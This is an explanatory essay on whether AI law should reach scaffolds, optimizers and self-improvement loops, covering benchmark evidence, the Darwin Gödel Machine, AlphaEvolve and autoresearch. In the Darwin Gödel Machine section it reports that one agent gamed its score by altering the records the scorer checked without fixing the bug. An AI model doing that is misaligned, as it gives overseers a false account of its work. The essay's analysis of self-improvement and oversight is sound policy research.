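# Should AI law reach the software around a model? Scaffolds, optimizers and self-improvement loops

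## Models, scaffolds, optimizers and drivers

Most laws and bills aimed at the most powerful AI attach duties to a trained model, or to the amount of computation used to train it. But almost everyone uses such a model through other software, which gives the model instructions, runs commands for it, stores its notes and prompts it to try again. Much of what the AI can do for people depends on this software, and some of the software now also helps build the next model. Lawmakers therefore face the question of whether the surrounding software should carry legal duties too, and if so, which software and whose duties. Few of them had this question in mind when they wrote their definitions.

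### From weights to a working agent

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong day to users in New Zealand, and its owner wants an AI to fix the bug. The AI's most basic component is its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training has set. To get any output from the weights, a computer also needs the architecture, which specifies exactly which operations to apply to the input and the weights, and in what order. The weights and architecture together make up a model. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

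If the owner pastes in the bug report and the right file, the model may well write a plausible correction. But it can't open the other files, and nobody knows yet whether the correction works. The scaffold fills these gaps. It puts a system prompt in front of every request, a fixed text that explains the job and the form replies should take. It also provides tools. A language model only produces text, so a program reads that text, recognises a request such as "run this command", carries it out and pastes the result into the next input. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold stores the record of the work so far, shortens it when it grows too long and sends it with each call. After an edit, the scaffold runs the calendar program's tests. If one fails, it sends the error message back to the model for another attempt, until the tests pass or the allotted time or money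 runs out.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle between user, model and tools as the core of Codex, the company's coding software. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) counts everything around the cycle as scaffold, including the permission rules and the policies for retrying and stopping. Engineers often call the scaffold a "harness". The cycle and scaffold together make the model an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define an agent as a model inside a loop with tools and memory, which excludes the same model when someone calls it only once.

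How much the scaffold adds is disputed. Researchers often measure it with collections of software bugs such as SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that human annotators checked for solvability. SWE-bench keeps one leaderboard for systems of any design and another on which every model gets the same minimal scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects reported scores for different scaffolds, which range from 23.2% to 38.8% for the older GPT-4o but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Part of that smaller range may come from mixing two versions of the model.

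The newest figures suggest a smaller role for the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models, each under three scaffolds, on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold did affect how many tokens (fragments of text) a model used. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. But all three were competent general-purpose scaffolds, so the result shows the effect of swapping one for another, not of working without one. The choice of model also explained little of the variance, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop regulating models.

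### Loops that improve the AI

A person wrote the scaffold in the calendar example, but a program can also write one or repeatedly revise it. Another piece of software, the driver, then requests a change, tests it, keeps or discards it, and starts again. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the driver runs an agent on a batch of tasks, groups the failures by pattern, and prompts the agent's model to propose small edits to its own scaffold. Accepted edits go into the next version and rejected ones into a log. The model's weights and the evaluator that grades the results never change. For the bug-fixer, an edit might add a rule that it must reproduce a bug before changing any code.

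A loop can also change the model's weights. Here the driver collects many attempts, scores them, and runs a training step that makes the successful ones more likely. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) built a loop that revises both scaffold and weights, so they could compare what each contributes. On a test of choosing the right criminal charge from 191 in Chinese law, revising the scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from 13.5% to 50.0%. When progress stalled, weight updates raised it to 70.1%. That last figure may be inflated, because the scripts that earned rewards during training appear to have run against the test set itself. The distinction between scaffold and weight updates is common, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also sorts methods first by whether they update the model or the scaffold.

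A loop over training methods does not change the running agent, so an inspector who compared today's weights and scaffold with last month's would find no difference. AI proposes changes to the code, data or architecture that a company will use to train its next model, and experiments test them. The full gain appears only once that model exists. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, classify this as "auto research" and note that its improvements compound across systems rather than within one.

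The term "recursive self-improvement" describes a process in which each better AI helps to make the next, but people disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic score decides and people audit the outcome, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work they found uses an automatic score and a human auditor. They add that outsiders can see only what the leading companies publish about their own practice. This gap matters because the most advanced loops would be at those companies.

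The word "optimizer" causes trouble in all of this, because it names two different things. In training, an optimizer is the rule that adjusts the weights. In its simplest form,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the error on training examples, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. But engineers also give the name to a search program that generates variants of a prompt, or of a piece of code, scores each on sample tasks and keeps the best. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) treats prompt optimization and weight optimization side by side and cites earlier work that combined them. Some prompt optimizers even borrow the vocabulary of training and call a model's written criticism of a prompt a "textual gradient".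 Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested such methods and found that they often help, but that the analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. For a legislator the practical difference is access. Adjusting weights requires having them, or a service that trains them on request, while anyone who can pay to query a model and score its answers can run a prompt optimizer on it.

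Does it matter for oversight which part a loop changes? Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that it does. They picture a craftsman whose hands are fixed but whose workshop is not; the weights are the hands. If the quality of the work starts at $V_0$ and cannot exceed some maximum $B$, the gains $g_t$ from successive rounds of revision obey

$$\sum_t g_t \le B - V_0$$

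and so must shrink toward zero. Frozen weights impply such a maximum eventually (they assume this, and say so). Rewriting the scaffold, however, may widen what the system can reach on the way there. Companies' safety frameworks schedule new assessments largely around training events, so a rewrite between two assessments would prompt no fresh look.

The idea that frozen weights limit how much a scaffold can add remains a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the decisive experiment, which would hold one model fixed and add scaffold abilities one at a time, but they did not run it. Gains from repeated revision did taper off in their data, but the edits of human programmers before AI tools tapered in much the same way, so frozen weights need not be the cause. Even if there is a ceiling, nobody can locate it, so it is of little use to a regulator.

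### Where the model ends

Any rule that treats a model differently from the software around it needs to define the boundary between them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of either "AI model" or "AI system". They propose definitions for AI built on neural networks. Under these, a model is the trained parameters (the weights) together with the architecture needed to use them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any additional components.

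Sun and colleagues use a two-part test for whether an element belongs to the model. It qualifies only if it is both a component of the system, rather than something that passes through it, and made up of trained parameters. They include architecture on separate grounds, because parameters cannot compute anything without it. Sun and colleagues graded the first five elements below; the scaffold and the driver are further applications of the same test.

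| Element | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Arguable | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Yes, if built in | No | No |
| Output filter | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold | Yes | Normally none | No |
| Driver | Depends on where it runs | No | No |

A retrieval database stores documents from which software adds relevant passages to the prompt. It holds data, not parameters. The system prompt's status is arguable, because Sun and colleagues allow in one place that a stored prompt can be a core component and elsewhere class it as an input. It has no trained parameters, so it stays outside the model either way. An output filter that blocks listed words is plain code, while one that a company trained to spot dangerous answers has parameters. Sun and colleagues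 count trained parts as a single model when they produce one inference together and cannot do so apart. A trained filter that works on its own therefore looks more like a second model inside the same system.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small set of trained numbers, called an adapter, to a model's frozen weights. The adapter counts as part of the model. Hebbar and colleagues updated weights this way, so their loop changed the model even though the original weights file stayed the same.

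The scaffold is part of the system. Sun and colleagues class agents as systems but leave open whether an agent's tools belong to the system too, so it is unclear whether a public search engine would be regulated as part of the calendar agent that calls it. Even the scaffold's "no" in the last column can change. In the Chinese law test, an edit to the scaffold added a new model, a small statistical classifier of a kind that has to be fitted to examples and therefore has trained parameters.

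The driver is harder to classify. If it ships inside a product and revises the scaffold while customers use it, it is a component of the product's AI system. If it runs on a developer's own machines, taking in an agent and producing a better one, it is separate from that agent, much as a compiler is separate from the program it compiles. The driver and the model that proposes the edits may well form a system of their own, but nobody sells that system.

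Some of the confusion over the word "model" can be traced to changes in how the OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly wealthy countries, has defined it. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment, something like a map, and a separate element called "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged the two to simplify the description. Its diagram put the model in the place of the operational logic, but its text still described the model as a representation. By 2024 the OECD was describing the model as a core component that makes inferences, in a document where Sun and colleagues count several conflicting senses of the word. The OECD acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

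The wording of the OECD's definition of an AI system matters more because others have copied it. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces the definition into a US federal risk framework, Colorado's AI Act and the EU's AI Act, and warns that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition, so laws that borrow it have to specify who is responsible.

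### Five things a law could regulate

When the technical meaning of "model" is too narrow for a law's purpose, Sun and colleagues advise lawmakers to widen the law's scope openly rather than stretch the word. Lawmakers still have to choose the regulated unit, which is what the duties attach to. It could be the model, the system, the company, an activity, or the auxiliary software itself.

The model is an identifiable object, usually with one developer, and its training compute is a number that lawmakers can write into a statute. But BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that users can scaffold a model after its release in ways that developers find hard to predict, which makes training compute a poorer guide to what the model can do. Researchers express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to produce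 the same improvement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the worry that continual learning, in which weights keep changing in use, would make it even harder to say which object the law means.

Regulating the system also covers the scaffold and shifts the focus to whoever assembled it. A Shanghai court, for example, convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat, who had built on someone else's model. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems, and a driver used only inside the laboratory does not fit easily into either category.

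*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company, with a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing. The rules would cover internal use and secret training methods as well as finished models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that they would apply to perhaps five to ten American firms. They would not cover a small group with downloaded weights and a good driver.

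A rule on an activity, such as running an improvement loop without human review, would apply to anyone who does it, whatever software they use. But that activity is hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering, now that programmers routinely use AI to write code for AI. Rules on auxiliary software would name scaffolds, optimizers or drivers directly, but these are often short, general programs. A search routine that tunes a prompt, for example, may tune a database just as well.

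Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case in which these choices lead to different results. A developer uses a model above a compute threshold to discover a better architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model that stays below the threshold. A rule on models doesn't cover the new model unless it inherits the legal status of the earlier one. A rule on companies covers it if the developer is big enough, and a rule on activities applies if the search for the architecture counted as a regulated activity. A rule on auxiliary software covers the driver that ran the search, and perhaps binds only whoever wrote that driver. It is therefore useful to ask what any AI law, bill or ruling covers, what it leaves out, and who must comply.

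## Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A model that revises its own scaffold, as in *Self-Harness*, can improve a system without extra training compute. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how much improvement this can produce.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code, asks a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. But the improver is itself a piece of code, so it can take itself as input:

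$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model, and $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by how well the code it produces performs on a set of practice tasks. Average scores on a hard puzzle about noisy strings of bits rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver that GPT-4 had refined on that puzzle also did better than the original on five other problems. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

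### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Two years later, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a whole coding agent. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier described a hypothetical "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Because nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They also kept many variants of the agent, an idea borrowed from evolution.

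The run begins with one deliberately simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them, and it is the first entry in an archive. In each round, the driver picks a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of test tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours neglected ones. An agent that solves half the tasks but has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050, about the same as a childless agent that solves only a fifth of them (0.047).

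OpenAI's model o1 then reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the test results, and proposes one general improvement, written as a bug report. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits its own code to carry out that request, which produces a child agent. The driver tests the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising children get a further 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children on SWE-bench qualified. The whole cycle runs for 80 rounds.

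On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages that Zhang and colleagues ran with OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the gap probably arose because the winning agent was chosen by its score on the same tasks used to calculate the 38.0%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, nearly all of it spent on queries to other companies' models, whose weights the researchers did not need to access.

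Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. The final SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored below their own parents, so a search that discarded lower-scoring versions would never have reached it. Having the agent edit itself, the feature that gives the method its name, mattered less. When the unimproved starting agent made every edit, the loop still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, at less than half the cost. A law that defined self-improving AI as an agent that edits itself would not cover that setup.

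The improved scaffold also helped other models on SWE-bench. It raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%, and the Claude gain was larger than that of the model used in the search. On Polyglot, the scaffold found using o3-mini added just over a point to the scores of both Claude models (32.0% to 33.3%, and 35.6% to 36.8%). Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, though the Polyglot gains seem too small to show this.

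In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks, slightly fewer than its predecessor, even though it was the newer model, so the scaffold was probably holding it back. The starting agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which is a handicap in a large codebase. One of the most productive edits in the run let the agent replace a single passage instead. Later edits had it make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose among them. Experienced engineers would recognise these changes. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had built for SWE-bench but fell short of the best commercial ones.

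The loop also sometimes gamed its score. In a side experiment, one agent got a perfect score by changing the records that the scoring program checked, without fixing the underlying fault. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of improvement until someone has read the code.

### Searches that followed

In Zhang and colleagues' system, agents could not change how the search chose parents or filled the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that makes this procedure editable too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reuses test records from other family lines to get more out of each edit and avoid further testing. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, has no separate search. It starts from a minimal scaffold and extends it while working on a bug. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the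 Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites all the code that runs it, including its system prompt and tools, and keeps notes on its evolution next to that code.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong outside agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, to rewrite the scaffold. Most earlier optimizers of prompts and code showed the proposing model only scores or short summaries of past attempts. Meta-Harness instead saves the code, scores and complete run records of every earlier scaffold as files that the agent can search freely. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. On a text classification test, the best scaffold reached 56.7% when the agent had the run records and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores. OpenEvolve, a program search in the style of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, reached 43.3% with the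 same number of trials. A typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

Some of these gains carried over to other models. A scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, the search started from two good hand-built scaffolds. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7%, with the better of the two, to 76.4%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5's from 33.7% to 37.6%. These gains are modest next to the 30 points of the Darwin Gödel Machine. An automatic search has much less room to improve a scaffold that people have already tuned. Lee and colleagues also searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

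Weaker models seem to gain more from a better scaffold. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a search called HarnessX, which gained 14.5% on average over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and 44% with a small Qwen model on a simulated household task. *CoTrace* (2026) cites work in which scaffold search let small models with frozen weights recover a large part of the most advanced models' performance. The purpose is often to save money, as in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), which adapts scaffolds automatically to build agents that are 90% cheaper. Small models are a problem for a law with a compute threshold, because they stay below the threshold whatever anyone builds around them.

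### Converting the gain into training compute

To compare a scaffold with a bigger training run, one needs a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its performance with the improvement added. Then estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to perform that well without it. The gain is

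$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a model trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations solves 30% of a set of tasks, and 45% in a new scaffold. If it would take $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a model that solves 45% without the scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. On these tasks, the scaffolded model performs like one above a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but its training compute is still well below that threshold.

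Davidson and colleagues applied this to improvements published up to 2023 and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Their list included prompting methods and many techniques that retrain the model a little, such as teaching it to use a web browser, though people often quote the numbers as if they described only scaffolds. Of the three scaffolding methods on the list, two had too little data for an estimate. The third, an agent called LATS, was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute on one set of short programming problems, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

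The multiplier also need not be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies the measure to training methods and replaces the single number with a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs only $C/f(C)$ compute to match the old one at compute $C$. A method may save little compute at small scale and a lot at large scale. If scaffolds behave similarly, a regulator could not multiply every other model's training compute by a gain measured on one model. The multiplier also depends on what "without the scaffold" means, because an agent needs some scaffold to run, and a cruder baseline makes any replacement look better.

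Gundlach, Brown and colleagues instead measured how scaffolds affect cost, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models, many of them in more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that ordinary progress cuts prices about tenfold a year, so such a switch would equal about two years of progress. After controlling for price and benchmark, they also found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did.

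*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found almost no such effect, but it compared competent general-purpose scaffolds with each other. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark with one general-purpose scaffold. They acknowledge that their results depend on that baseline and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

### One model in several scaffolds

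A poor scaffold would make evaluators underestimate the models they test. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) responded to readers who suspected that the nonprofit's own simple scaffolds had this effect. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. METR compared the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with those from its default scaffolds. When it resampled the data many times, Claude Code outperformed the default scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code hardly changed its result.

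METR attributes this result to companies building these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run unattended. Many runs ended with GPT-5 in Codex offering further help, though no user was there. The result shows that these commercial scaffolds add little to unattended work, but a scaffold tuned for such work might still help more.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found a much larger effect. It used SWE-bench to compare the strongest available model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised average success by almost 40%. Historically, each new model in the minimal scaffold had scored below the previous generation's best agent. The gap seemed to be narrowing in the most recent tests, but AISI could not tell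 whether scaffolds had stopped mattering, the benchmark had become too easy, or builders had not yet caught up with the new models.

A pre-registered experiment, Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), addresses part of that uncertainty. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Instead, on the harder questions, Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 points, while GPT-5.5 showed a gap of only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, and the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Even with these caveats, the results did not support his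 prediction.

Starace also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when researchers made little effort to get the best out of it, and 62.2% when they made a lot. The Darwin Gödel Machine, using a model of the same name, improved from 20% to 50% by rewriting itself, which still left it below the high-effort score.

Among coding agents that are already competent, the choice of scaffold mostly affects how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found pass rates within 8 points of each other for the same model, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. The TerminalBench-2 leaderboard is an exception. Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the higher figure from the published code. Several teams had been tuning their scaffolds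 against that benchmark. Large gaps in pass rate therefore tend to appear when one scaffold is crude or another is tuned to the benchmark.

### Added or revealed

These results could mean that scaffolds add capability, so a rule based only on the model would miss part of what the system can do. They could also mean that scaffolds only reveal what the model could already do, and that better models soon perform as well without them. The difference matters for law, but each interpretation fits some parts of a scaffold.

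If a scaffold has the model make ten attempts and keeps the best, the result is evidence of the model's ability, since the model produced the winning answer itself. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software bugs. The best one solved 147, but between them the five solved 184, so the model could fix 37 bugs that its best scaffold had missed. Some of those 37 are probably luck, since the same scaffold run twice would not solve exactly the same bugs. A search engine, by contrast, supplies facts that are not in the model's weights. Scaffolds can even take over the reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini to use on questions about what people in a story believe. The best of these scaffolds tracked the beliefs in a structured form and worked out answers with deterministic code, so its score is only weak evidence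 of GPT-5.4-mini's own ability.

There is good evidence for absorption. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports about 74% on SWE-bench Verified for Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, with a recent model. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and $22,000 to reach 50% with an older model. *CHART* (2026) found that a search agent's scores varied by 10.2 points across three scaffolds before further training and by 2 to 4 points after it. That training deliberately rotated the model through different scaffolds, so the result shows that a developer can train away the model's dependence on its scaffold, but not that the dependence disappears without such training.

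Zhang and colleagues accept that better models have made scaffolds simpler on current benchmarks. But they argue that models still cannot internalize things like external memory, advanced tools and parallel work, and that harder tasks will need them. Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to remain important, though they allow that future models might build whatever tools they need on the spot. Live-SWE-agent already does some of this. The evidence suggests that better models eventually manage without elaborate scaffolds on any given benchmark, but that scaffolds help again on harder tasks. The period before models catch up matters most to a regulator, because an older model in a good scaffold can then do things that its developer's tests did not find.

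If scaffolds mainly reveal capability, the law can keep regulating the model rather than the scaffold, provided it requires demanding tests. A developer would have to try several strong scaffolds, including some tuned to the danger in question, and give the agent a large computing budget. AISI reported in 2026 that fixed limits on computing per task can understate what agents can do, especially newer ones. An automatic scaffold search now takes hours, so it would be reasonable to require one before release. Davidson and colleagues also suggested a "safety buffer", where protective measures start before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. People who build scaffolds later would need no duties, because the developer would already have allowed for their work.

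If scaffolds add capability, even careful testing before release cannot be enough, because the tools and methods that matter may not exist yet. Either whoever assembles the system would have to take on some duty, or the developer would have to test again when scaffolds improve substantially. Small models would also need attention, because a compute threshold exempts them and they appear to gain the most from scaffolds. Secrecy rules would have to change too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that people discuss the security of scaffolds much less than the security of weights, and that the code behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. A leaked scaffold that works with many models could improve all of them at once.

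Enforcement is much harder under the second approach. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations can afford, while the Darwin Gödel Machine cost less than $25,000. Many thousands of people could run such a search, and most of them want an agent that fixes bugs more cheaply. A duty on all of them would be disproportionate to the risk. A narrower duty could apply to those who offer a scaffolded system to the public or build one for a dangerous purpose, but it would not cover a company that improves its scaffolds only for its own use.

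## AI used to improve AI training

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness rewrote scaffolds without changing any model's weights. Other loops try to improve training, to produce either a better model or the same model for less money. They range from loops that run on one graphics chip to loops that involve much of a company.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs. A user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator program that scores candidates. The software around the language model keeps a database of programs. In each round it puts some of the better ones in a prompt, and the model writes changes to them, a step that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens to mutation. The software then compiles and scores the new versions and adds the best correct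 ones to the database.

If the driver ranked programs by score alone, near-copies of one program would soon fill the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the driver can avoid this by running several populations side by side, or by grouping programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeping good ones from each group.

The evaluator determines which changes are kept, so a badly specified goal misdirects the whole search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

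Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, reported in 2025 what it had done for Google's own AI training. Training a model like Gemini involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, which the chips do in smaller blocks, and a rule chooses the size of the blocks. AlphaEvolve found a rule that made this code 23% faster on average than the one Google's engineers had written. It took days, where engineers had needed months. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. If the code had taken up a share $f$ of that time, then

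$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01$$

which puts $f$ at about a twentieth. Even if the code took no time at all, training would be only about 5% shorter. AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, for AI training and for everything else Google runs.

Gemini models wrote these changes and later Gemini models benefited, so this was already a kind of improvement loop. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that one full cycle took months. The faster code would not affect whether a model crosses a compute threshold, because training compute is measured in arithmetic operations and the chips still perform the same number of them in less time.

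### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much smaller loop in March 2026. His open-source project, autoresearch, has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent must not change it. The second is the training script, and the agent may change anything in it. It contains a complete small language model, the optimizer that adjusts the model's weights, and the code that runs the training. The third contains short instructions in English, which a person writes.

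Those instructions serve as the driver. They tell an ordinary coding agent to look at the current state of the project, try an idea in the training script, run it and read the result. If the score improves, the agent saves the change and starts again. If not, it restores the previous version. If the run crashes, it tries a few repairs before giving up. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the project, compares the instruction file to a brief for a graduate student.

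The score is the number of bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not seen before:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next fragment, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. A lower figure means better prediction. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into fragments differently. Every run lasts exactly five minutes, so a change can improve the score by teaching the model more per step or by fitting more steps into the time. One chip runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

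Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that improved a small model. With so many attempts scored on the same text, a few would look like improvements by luck, but the 20 also helped when he tried them on a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He had already tuned the code by hand. Such changes might not help a model thousands of times larger, because the value of a training method can depend heavily on scale.

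The search was also cruder than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, since it kept no archive and never built on a version that scored worse. It was probably enough because the gains from small adjustments to training often add up.

A fast chip performs around $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a night of 100 runs uses at most about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is less than a millionth of the $10^{26}$-operation threshold in several laws.

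### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the loop consists of staff and thousands of tasks, with no single program running it, and Claude does a growing share of the tasks. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025, according to Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

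Eight times the code need not mean eight times the research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what it does mean. Suppose researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model of production, multiplying code output by $M$ multiplies a researcher's total output by

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

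if coding took half the time. Kwa found that the answer barely moves when he varies how well code can substitute for other work. It moves a good deal if the new code is worth less than the old. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable work when they could use AI. Correcting for that brings the estimate down to about 2. His own central estimate was 2.5. Because research also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI does not multiply, he thought the effect on the overall pace of progress would be smaller, at under a doubling.

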